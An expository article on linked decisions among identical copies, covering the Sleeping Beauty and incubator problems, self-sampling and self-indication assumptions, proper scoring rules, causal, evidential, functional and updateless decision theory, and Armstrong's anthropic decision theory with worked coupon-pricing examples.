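# Linked decisions and linked estimates among identical copies

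## Copies, estimates and the problem of counting observers

Linked decisions are decisions by different agents that cannot vary independently. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, they arise mostly in problems about copies, which are identical agents with identical evidence. In one such problem, a machine tosses a fair coin where nobody can see it. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one agent in a sealed room. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical agents in separate, identical rooms. The machine then asks each agent for the probability that the coin landed tails.

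Suppose the coin fell tails. The agent in Room 1 answers 0.6. The agent in Room 2 has the same mind and hears the same question, so she goes through the same thoughts and must also answer 0.6. Their answers are linked estimates, for the same reason that identical copies choose the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Letting the agents roll dice changes little. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that two copies might each accept a bet with some probability, but that both would name the same probability.

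An agent in one of these rooms has to decide what to believe about the coin when she cannot tell which agent she is or whether there is another one. She also has to work out what she is doing when she picks a number, if her choice also determines someone else's answer. Most of the argument about belief uses the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, credits the puzzle's name to Robert Stalnaker, who had seen similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the standard form, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again, but if it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. Beauty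 knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The puzzle is what credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, she should then give to heads.

The "incubator" form has no sleeper or drug. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and differs slightly from the machine and coin of the opening example. Bostrom's machine makes two men on heads rather than tails, and they have beards of different colours that they cannot see in the dark. Armstrong's version makes identical copies, one on heads and two on tails. Room 1 then corresponds to Monday and Room 2 to Tuesday.

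Both forms depend on self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. If the coin fell tails, Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday live in the same world and agree on every fact about it, and differ only in their position in time.

A halfer answers 1/2. On Sunday Beauty gave heads a credence of 1/2 because the coin is fair. She knew she would wake up at least once, so waking up rules nothing out and gives her no reason to change that credence. She cannot tell the two tails wakings apart, so she splits the remaining 1/2 evenly between them.

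Thirders answer 1/3, and Elga argues for that answer as follows. If Beauty learned that the coin fell tails, Monday and Tuesday would still feel exactly the same to her, so she should give them equal credence. "Tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" were therefore equally likely for her before she learned it. If she learned instead that the day is Monday, she should give heads 1/2. The researchers only need the result by Tuesday, so they could toss the coin after waking her on Monday, and the order should make no difference to her credence. She would then be considering a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" were therefore equally likely too. All three possibilities are equally likely, and the coin falls heads in only one of them, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

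The two positions come out as follows, with Room 1 and Room 2 in place of the days for the incubator.

| Claim | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday, given heads | 1 | 1 |
| Monday, given tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
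| Heads, given Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The bottom row shows the difficulty for the halfer, who must give heads 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. The thirder's difficulty is that Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and could predict the drop on Sunday. Elga accepts this and attributes the drop to a change in her situation, because on Monday, unlike on Sunday, the truth about the coin bears on what day it might be.

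In the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues against letting Beauty give heads 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, although most people would like to give that answer. His argument can be put in terms of an agent who is about to read the number on her door. If she reads "2", she will be certain of tails. Since that reading would raise her credence in tails, reading "1" must lower it, or her credences are inconsistent. An agent who starts at 1/2 for tails must therefore fall below 1/2 on reading "1", and the halfer falls to 1/3. An agent who wants to be at 1/2 after reading "1" must start higher, as the thirder does at 2/3.

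Counting cases does not settle whether halfers or thirders are right. If the experiment is run 1,000 times, there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Thirders favour this statistic, but about half of the *runs* are heads-runs, and a halfer can ask why wakings should be the unit. Armstrong takes this to show that long-run frequency, usually the easiest way to say what a probability is, cannot provide an answer here until somebody decides what to count. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues that both camps are mistaken and offers a hybrid view.

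### Who counts as an observer

Halfers cannot appeal to an earlier credence in the incubator case, because it has no Sunday and the agent is newly made. They therefore need a principle that doesn't depend on an earlier credence, and they usually use the self-sampling assumption (SSA). An agent who reasons by SSA gives each world its prior, which is the probability an outsider would give it without using the fact that the agent exists in it. Within each world, she then reasons as if she were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist there and belong to her reference class, the set of observers among whom she counts herself. If that class contains only the agents in the rooms, her credences stay at the priors of 1/2 and 1/2, and she is a halfer.

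The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the thirder's counterpart. An agent who reasons by SIA treats herself as a random pick from all the observers she might be, across all the possible worlds together. A world with twice as many such observers gets twice the weight. (Bostrom uses the name for something narrower, the principle that one's existence favours hypotheses with many observers; Armstrong points out that his own SIA is what Bostrom would call SSA and SIA combined.)

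The choice of reference class affects the agent's credence when other people are present. Suppose N people stand in a corridor outside the rooms, whichever way the coin falls, and know that they are in the corridor. Suppose also that the agent in the room includes them in her reference class. On heads, one observer in N + 1 is in a room, and on tails, two in N + 2 are. A randomly chosen observer is more likely to be in a room on tails, so under SSA, finding herself in a room is evidence for tails. Her credence in heads is (N + 2)/(3N + 4). This is 1/2 with nobody in the corridor, 3/7 with one person and about 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows.

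So the halfer's answer of 1/2 depends on leaving everybody else out of the reference class. As outsiders are added, the answer falls more steeply when the worlds differ more in the number of people they contain. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, works through a case with one person on heads and 99 on tails. The SSA answer for heads starts at 1/2, drops to about 0.34 with a single outsider, and falls towards 1/100 as more join the class. The SIA answer is 1/100 however many outsiders there are.

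SIA answers don't depend on the choice of reference class, provided the class contains every situation the agent might be in, a condition Armstrong gives in a footnote. In the corridor case, an SIA reasoner multiplies the heads world's weight by its N + 1 observers, then by the share of them who are in a room, 1/(N + 1), which gives 1. For tails, she multiplies by N + 2 and then by 2/(N + 2), which gives 2. The ratio is 1 to 2 for any N, so heads gets 1/3. If Beauty left the Tuesday wakings out of the class, she would count one waking on heads and one on tails, and would say 1/2 even under SIA. She would also be treating it as certain that today is Monday, which she has no grounds for.

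Bostrom shows that common sense only partly settles the reference class for SSA. Suppose an agent knows that she is in Room 1, and that on tails the machine also put something in Room 2. If that was another person, an SSA reasoner gives tails 1/3, by the door-number argument above. If it was a rock, she gives tails 1/2, because she could never have found herself being a rock, so rocks are outside the class. But Bostrom also lists chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have not heard about the experiment and people who could not follow the reasoning, and he leaves open at that point which of them belong. If one of these was in Room 2, the agent's probability for tails would depend on whether it belongs to the class, which is odd given that she already knows which room she is in.

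### Scores and choices

An agent who gains by sounding confident may believe that an event has probability 0.7 but report 1. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive by rewarding or penalising estimates so that she expects to do at least as well by reporting the probability she holds as by reporting any other. The rule is *strictly* proper if she expects every other answer to do worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to work by Brier in 1950. Under Brier's rule, which is still the simplest, the forecaster reports a probability p, and her penalty is the square of the difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

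Take an agent who believes that tails has probability 0.7. If she names p, she expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²,

which rearranges to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The square cannot go below zero, so the best she can do is make it zero by saying 0.7, for an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 0.5 would cost her 0.25 on average, and so would saying 0.9. Saying 1 would cost 0.3. The squaring matters. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, she would expect 0.7 − 0.4p, and her best answer would be a flat 1.

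The rule can be written as a penalty to minimize or a reward to maximize, and the best answer is the same either way. Armstrong (2018), in *Anthropics and Fermi*, uses the reward form, which is the same square with a minus sign in front, and extends it to agents whose estimates are linked. Waghmare and Ziegel's forecaster issues one forecast and receives one penalty. In the incubator case, tails results in two penalties for what is in effect a single choice of number, and the definition of a proper scoring rule does not determine whether to add or average them.

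The rule does, however, turn an estimate into an act chosen for its consequences, so theories of choice apply. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Since nothing passes between the two rooms, an agent who follows CDT treats the other agent's answer as unaffected by her own, even if she is sure that the two will match. However much she cares about the other agent's penalty, she ignores it when choosing her number because she cannot affect it. Armstrong likewise concludes that causal agents will not cooperate with a distant counterpart in such situations, since neither one's decision causes the other's.

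Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. If an agent in the incubator names 0.6, she can be practically certain that the other agent, if there is one, also names 0.6. So when she compares 0.6 with 0.7, she compares a world where every agent names 0.6 with one where every agent names 0.7, and on tails she counts two penalties for her answer. This reasoning does not require perfect copies. Armstrong writes that two evidential agents can cooperate if they merely think it likely that they will decide alike. He also mentions a complaint that EDT is undefined, but does not pursue it.

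Tails creates twice as many agents as heads, and a theory must either explain away this factor of two or account for it through an agent's beliefs, the effects of her choice, or her values. Thirders include it in the credence. An agent who follows EDT can keep her credence at 1/2 and include the factor when she works out how many answers go with her own. Alternatively, the factor may depend on whether she thinks two bad estimates are worse than one when the same mind produced both, which seems to be a question more about her values than about the coin. Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, complained that work on these problems overemphasizes probabilities and ignores whether the copies see their actions as linked.

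## Choosing for every copy at once: functional and updateless decision theory

Causal and evidential reasoners give opposite advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin with this case. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The agent's payoffs, with dollars standing for utility, are these:

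| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows CDT treats the probability q that her twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000q, and defecting is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Her twin makes the same calculation, so they both defect and get $1,000 each.

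An agent who follows EDT expects her twin to match her, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. More generally, if the twin matches her move with probability r, cooperating is worth 1,000,000r and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Cooperating is better when r exceeds 0.5005.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that her twin runs the same procedure. She gets $1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate", since both then cooperate, and $1,000 if it is "defect", since both then defect. She therefore cooperates, as the EDT agent does, but for a different reason, and the two theories lead to different choices in other problems.

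The case for treating the twins' moves as one choice starts from the fact that exact, deterministic copies with the same input always make the same move. Two of the four cells in the table are therefore impossible, and the causal argument for defecting depends on them. According to that argument, if the agent's twin cooperates, she can get $1,001,000 by defecting instead of $1,000,000, but no pair of exact copies ever produces that result.

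The case gains further support from how CDT's advice changes over time. Suppose an agent learns on Sunday that a machine will copy her overnight and put both copies into the dilemma on Monday, and suppose she cares what happens to them. Under CDT, if she could bind herself on Sunday, she should bind herself to cooperate, because that one act would cause both of Monday's moves. On Monday, however, CDT recommends that each copy defect. Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding point about other problems, and argue that a theory is a weak candidate for the correct account of rational choice if, by its own standards, agents should stop using it. They report that some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency and call it rational.

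The idea is older than FDT. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twins' dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Leaving it corresponds to cooperating, a full box corresponds to a cooperating twin, and the four payoffs are the ones in the table. Anyone who takes both boxes can defect against her twin for the same reason, so the equivalence doesn't settle what to do. Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating in 1983 and called the reasoning "superrationality". He claimed that players in a symmetric game who know that they are all ideal reasoners should expect to reach the same answer, so each should make the move that is best if everybody makes it. His players need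 not be copies, so he assumes more about what reasoning alone can settle.

Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, makes this argument using a version in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that taking both boxes is rational because an agent who can see the money is certain to get $1,000 more that way, even though almost everybody who takes one box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it adds to the situation the agent is already in or by how agents who choose that way tend to fare. Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view. They agree that someone could rig a problem to reward people for how they decide, for example by always picking the alphabetically first option.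 But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent does, and any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The charge of rigging seems weaker still against the twins problem, where nobody is predicting or rewarding anything and the other player is just working through the same question.

### A node for the decision

FDT needs an account of the link between two agents when neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this link with two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's display, but both displays depend on the same sum. They call this "subjunctive dependence". If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match without any such dependence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner of the one in Paris had bought a green one.

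They put the three theories into formulas that differ only in how the agent imagines doing something. In each formula, a is a possible act, x is what the agent has observed, V is the value of the outcome and E is the expected value according to her beliefs P. ACT and OBS stand for her act and her observations. The "do" operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it on a graph G, and leaves the rest alone. The agent picks the a that maximizes:

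- EDT: E[V | OBS = x, ACT = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The expression FDT(P, G, x) in the last line is a variable in the agent's own model of the world. It stands for whatever her decision procedure outputs when it runs on beliefs P, graph G and observation x.

For the twins, the graph has this variable as a node at the top, with arrows to the agent's act and her twin's act, and arrows from both acts to the payoff. The agent first sets the top node to "cooperate", which makes both acts "cooperate" and the payoff $1,000,000. She then sets it to "defect", which gives her $1,000. The first payoff is higher, so she cooperates. A causal agent using the same graph would instead set the node for her own act. Her twin's act is not downstream of that node, so it would stay the same, and defecting would look better by $1,000.

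The calculation also works when the match is imperfect. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, setting the node to "take one box" gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "take both" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who knows that she follows FDT can be almost sure that she will cooperate, and so almost sure that her twin will. Under FDT, she should still cooperate rather than defect for the extra $1,000, because to work out what defecting would bring, she has to set the top node to "defect", and that changes her twin's act too. Her confidence that her twin will cooperate depends on her own procedure's output being "cooperate", so she cannot keep that confidence while supposing that the output is "defect".

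FDT and EDT recommend different acts in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer. Avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent who finds that smoking is evidence of the lesion refrains, although refraining doesn't prevent the cancer. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on how anybody reasons and so her graph has no arrow from her decision to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some refined versions of EDT also allow smoking here, but those versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The example shows that an FDT agent counts two agents' acts as one choice only if they come from the same computation, or from an accurate model of it, and not merely because they are correlated.

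Setting the node still poses a problem, because logic determines what a function outputs for a given input. If the procedure in fact outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning and have no satisfactory theory of it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They considered having the agent imagine using a different procedure instead, but found that this does not help. The predictor has modelled her actual procedure, so she would still have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure behaved differently.

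Their formula takes the graph as given, which avoids the problem of working out from evidence which things depend on a procedure's output. They do not know how to solve this problem, and call it perhaps the largest open one for the theory. It is easy for exact copies, because one node obviously determines what they all do. When agents are merely similar, it is harder to tell which of them run the same procedure.

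### From acts to policies

In the FDT formula, the agent uses the observation x only to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her procedure gives when it receives x. She then judges that output by its results in every situation, including those she can see she is not in. Agents who follow CDT or EDT instead condition on x, which means that they drop every possibility in which x is false.

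A case from Derek Parfit shows what this changes. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents keep the money. They know this in advance, so they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. If dying is a loss of $1,000,000, they lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. An FDT agent pays, so her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

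Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already built a theory around judging an output by all its consequences. The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post doesn't yet contain the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Any program that runs S, or a logically equivalent algorithm, on X will receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as such a program, one that may run S in many places. For each possible Y, S estimates how all the programs it cares about would run, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Unlike an updating agent, it never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the others.

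Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks an agent who has $100 to hand it over. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one who refuses has $100 either way. An agent who updates on seeing heads considers only the loss of $100 and refuses, while Dai's agent pays. The predictor's model of the agent is in effect a second copy, so the agent's answer on heads also determines what that copy answers when the coin lands tails.

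Dai's agent still responds to evidence. In another example from the same post, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn with five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, which is another proper scoring rule. The best plan over all the possible orders is to report the share of red balls among those left: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would give the same answers. Dai's agent reaches them by treating each estimate as an output to be chosen for its score, and it picks a good response to each history without a separate step in which it revises a belief.

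Dai's 2009 algorithm still chooses one output, for the input it has received. *Updateless Decision Theory* records that Dai later noticed a problem with this. Suppose a machine copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks option A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

The copy who sees 1 considers what her choice implies about the other copy's. If choosing A implies that the other also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and she expects nothing either way. If instead A implies B and B implies A, she expects $10 either way. In both cases she has no reason to prefer one option, so she may as well take A. The copy who sees 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing even though they know their reasoning is linked.

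The repair is to choose a policy, a complete map from observations to actions, before looking at the number. There are four maps here. Two give the same letter for both numbers and pay nothing. The other two are "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" and its reverse, and both pay $10 to each copy. As the copies are identical they settle the tie in the same way, and each then looks up her own number in the chosen map. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map f as

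EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability that history E results if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The algorithm finds the best map without using any input. It then receives X and returns whatever that map assigns to X.

*SUDT*, a post whose title stands for "simple updateless decision theory", offers a toy version that is easier to use for problems about observers. It has a set of possible worlds ω with prior probabilities P(ω), and a set of situations in which someone may have to act. A policy π assigns an act to every situation, o(ω, π) is the outcome of following π in world ω, and u is its utility. The best policy is the one with the highest value of

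EU(π) = Σ P(ω) × u(o(ω, π)),

summed over all the worlds. The probabilities are the priors throughout, whatever the agent has seen. For identical copies the link is built into π. Two copies with the same information are in the same situation, and a policy has only one entry for each situation, so it cannot give them different acts. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts the idea less formally: until Beauty learns what day it is, she can act as if she were her Monday self and her Tuesday self at once.

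### Ten people and a coin

Planning by the prior can recommend an act that looks plainly wrong to the person who has to perform it. The standard example is Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem. Psy-Kosh (a pseudonym) described twenty people drawing marbles from a bucket, to show that a puzzle about copies waking up in coloured rooms did not depend on copying. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives the simpler version that people now usually discuss.

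Ten people who all want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organizer makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider". On tails, nine of them become deciders. Each person learns her own status and nobody else's. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives the following:

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
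|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten can agree on a plan beforehand, everybody saying yea gives the charity 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 on average, and everybody saying nay gives it $700. Mixed plans do worse. The charity averages $130 with nine yeas and one nay, and $355 with one yea and nine nays. The policy that assigns nay to all ten people therefore has the highest value in the SUDT formula.

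After the coin lands, one of the ten hears that she is a decider. She had a 9 in 10 chance of hearing this on tails and a 1 in 10 chance on heads, so by ordinary conditioning she now gives tails a probability of 0.9. Yea seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, against $700 for nay. Every decider can make the same calculation, but if they all act on it, the charity receives $550 on average.

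Her credence of 0.9 is correct. In 1,000 runs, the organizer tells somebody "you are a decider" about 5,000 times, and about 4,500 of those announcements come after tails. But the charity is paid only once per run, and after tails nine deciders each count the same $1,000 when they work out what yea is worth. One reply to the puzzle has each decider count only her share of the donation. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to her and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so the original plan of nay is again better. This is an example of a more general worry about double counting, where a world gets extra weight for its copies in both the credence and the decision.

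Other replies question the assumption that the deciders will all switch together. A causal agent has to hold the others' answers fixed. If she expects everybody else to say nay, yea has an expected value of $10 (a 0.1 chance of the $100 paid on heads), against $700 for nay. If she expects them to say yea, she gets an expected $910 by joining them and $70 by saying nay. She should therefore do whatever the others do, but her theory does not determine what that is. Comparing $910 with $700 makes sense only if she both updates on being a decider and treats the nine answers as linked. An evidential agent who believes the ten reason alike does both, so she says yea.

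For an agent who follows FDT, the relevant node is the output of the shared procedure when it receives "you are a decider". That output determines one answer on heads and nine on tails. Using the prior of 1/2, she calculates an expected $550 for yea and $700 for nay, so she says nay. This reasoning requires all ten people to run the same procedure. In the SUDT version, each person has her own entry in the policy, and it makes sense for all of them to follow the best joint plan because they share the same aims.

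Whether the two methods disagree depends on p, the chance of tails. A planner should choose yea when 100 + 900p is more than 700, that is, when p is above 2/3. A decider who updates and assumes that the others will match her chooses yea whenever p is above 2/11. So when p is between roughly 0.18 and 0.67, she abandons the plan she would have agreed to.

*SUDT* has a more extreme case, with a million people and a coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. On heads, everybody has to guess how the coin fell, and all must say heads for the group to succeed. On tails, only one randomly chosen person has to guess, and she must say tails. Somebody who hears that she must guess can work out that heads is now about 1,000 times as likely as tails, because heads makes a million people guess and tails only one. If everybody acts on that estimate, the group succeeds only when the coin lands heads, one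 time in 1,000, whereas it would succeed 999 times in 1,000 if everybody said tails regardless.

### Where FDT and UDT differ

FDT and UDT agents make the same choices in all of these problems if the FDT agent also selects policies. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula in which the agent picks an act, but they say they prefer a version in which it picks a whole policy, and that the difference would not affect any problem in their paper. The difference would affect the game with the numbered copies.

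| Theory | What the agent varies | What she does with her observation | Twins | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her own act | Drops the possibilities it excludes | Defect | Match the others |
| EDT | Her act and whatever it is evidence for | Drops the possibilities it excludes | Cooperate | Yea |
| FDT | The output for this observation | Uses it to identify the output | Cooperate | Nay |
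| UDT | The whole policy | Looks up her act in the policy | Cooperate | Nay |

The two theories differ more deeply in how the agent works out what would follow from a different output. FDT uses surgery on a graph. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse this approach and, as far as Soares recalls, hopes for one closer to evidential conditioning. The agent would assign probabilities to logical claims she hasn't yet worked out, including claims about her own output, and would condition on those claims. Neither theory has a complete method. Dai's 2009 post relies on a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and leaves open how it would work. The difference hardly matters for exact copies, because both approaches change all the copies' outputs together.

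Whichever method the agent uses, her reliance on the prior can be criticised, because a bad prior can lead her to choose a bad policy. If the ten people wrongly believe that the coin favours tails by 3 to 1, they will plan to say yea, and an updateless agent will not revise those probabilities whatever she later observes. She can respond to evidence only in the ways she judged best under her prior. An updating agent with the same bad prior can revise it as evidence comes in, although in this problem learning that she is a decider would make her favour yea more strongly.

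Updating can also be described as a matter of values. An agent who updates may have stopped caring about the worlds she has ruled out, and such an agent could maximize expected utility under her prior and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. *SUDT* concedes that the argument for updatelessness needs an answer to this and offers two brief replies. The first is that an agent who learned that she existed only as a calculation, but could still affect the real world, would not stop caring about it. The second is that the redescription does not reproduce ordinary updating in every problem about observers. If the redescription is right, though, an agent can learn from a link between copies what her choice settles, but she still has to decide which of the results count.

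*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but changes the justification. It argues that the odd-looking advice comes from something like cooperation with one's past self and need not be presented as a theory of rational choice. That explanation fits the hitchhiker, who made a promise in the desert, and it could fit ten people who had agreed on a plan. It fits the incubator badly, because the agents there come into existence only after the coin has fallen, so no earlier self made a plan for them to keep. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which presents itself as the version of UDT and FDT for problems about observers, therefore needs a reason for them to act together that doesn't depend on such a plan.

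## Anthropic decision theory: acting without beliefs about which copy one is

The agents in the incubator need a reason to act together, although none of them made a plan beforehand. Armstrong offers one in anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he set out in 2011 and revised in 2017. A problem is "anthropic" when an agent's evidence includes the fact that she exists to consider it. Philosophers usually approach such problems by asking how probable it is that she is a particular observer. With ADT, she can decide what to do without assigning those probabilities.

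Under ADT, an agent works from the prior probability of each world, her preferences about what happens there, and the links between her decision and other agents' decisions. In the incubator, she keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each. She works out what would happen in each world if every copy did as she does, and picks the act with the best average result. She never needs a probability for "I am in Room 1", so she doesn't have to choose between SSA and SIA.

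Armstrong leaves that probability out on the grounds that nobody could infer it from her behaviour. A thirder who considers only her own purchase can end up paying the same price as a halfer who also counts her copy's purchase. If the two accept and refuse exactly the same deals, it is hard to see what they disagree about. This argument will not satisfy someone who has nothing to buy and only wants to know how the coin fell.

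The agent can still learn from ordinary evidence. If a reliable witness tells her that the coin favoured tails by 2 to 1, she changes her probabilities as any outsider would. ADT leaves out only the probabilities that differ between SSA and SIA.

### Three principles

Under the principle of *anthropic diachronic consistency*, if somebody copies an agent or erases her memory without changing her preferences, she should not afterwards make a choice that her earlier self would have paid to change.

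Suppose Beauty knows on Sunday that at each waking she can pay 60 pence for a coupon worth £1 if the coin fell tails, and that all the money comes from and goes to a charity she supports. If she buys every time, the charity loses 60 pence on heads and gains 80 pence on tails, an average gain of 10 pence. If she also knows that she will refuse when she wakes, then on Sunday she would pay a bystander almost 10 pence to make her accept. Anyone who understood this could charge her for something she could have done for free.

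A reader of *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a 2011 post presenting an early form of the theory, objected to this principle, arguing that Beauty has information on waking that she lacked on Sunday, so it makes perfect sense for her to choose differently. A reply proposes applying the principle to *conditional* decisions, which say what to do on receiving each piece of information. On Sunday, Beauty can already decide what to do if she wakes without knowing the day, and consistency requires her to follow that decision when she wakes. This removes the mismatch between the two situations, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks new information can make a good plan obsolete.

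The agents in the incubator problem are created after the coin toss, so they have no earlier self to be consistent with. The argument therefore relies on *irrelevant outside details*, the principle that agents should not change their decision because of facts outside the problem that affect neither their options nor any outcome they care about. Adding an earlier Beauty, who falls asleep before the toss and whom the machine then copies once or twice, would change nothing about the coin, the rooms or the coupons. So the agents should choose as they would if she had existed, which by consistency means choosing what she would have wanted.

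This step is easier to dispute. *Anthropic Decision Theory III* uses a similar axiom, under which an extra copy outside the rooms would never give anything up to change what the copies inside do. The paper concedes that some people will find this too strong, because the axiom assumes that creating or destroying extra copies makes no difference. Some SSA reasoners would object, since their credence in heads already depends on how many people are in the corridor.

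The post's replacement is that identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences decide as if a single agent controlled all their choices. This is plausible for exact copies, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

*Irrelevant inside details* says that agents should choose the same way in two problems if both have the same worlds with the same priors, the same available joint decisions, and the same utilities for the agents under each joint decision. The reasons for those utilities do not matter. The principle is needed for selfish copies because they do not share a goal, so an earlier self has no single wish for them all to carry out.

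### The price of a coupon

Armstrong applies these principles to the coupon from the charity example. At each waking, or in each room, an agent can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin fell tails. She values every pound equally, so the problem reduces to finding the highest price she should pay.

Take an agent with a single cause, whom Armstrong would call "selfless". The word has a technical meaning here: she cares about some state of the world and not about anybody's welfare, her own included. The cause needn't be a kind one. If the copies all buy, the cause loses x on heads, where there is one coupon, and gains 1 − x twice on tails. The expected gain is

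0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. She should therefore pay up to £2/3, or about 67 pence. At 70 pence, her cause would lose 70 pence on heads and gain only 60 on tails.

A thirder who thought only about her own coupon would pay up to the same price, because she would give it a 2/3 probability of paying out. The agent with a cause still gives tails a probability of 1/2, but she pays more than 50 pence because two coupons pay out if the coin lands tails.

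An agent who adds up the welfare of all the copies makes the same calculation and also pays up to £2/3. She can still favour herself over people who aren't copies. For example, she may prefer to eat a chocolate bar herself rather than let Snow White have it, provided she doesn't mind which Beauty gets it.

If she instead averages welfare over the copies, two gains of 1 − x count as an average gain of 1 − x. Her expected gain is

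0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x,

so she pays up to £1/2. This holds when she averages over the copies alone, since including outsiders would change the price.

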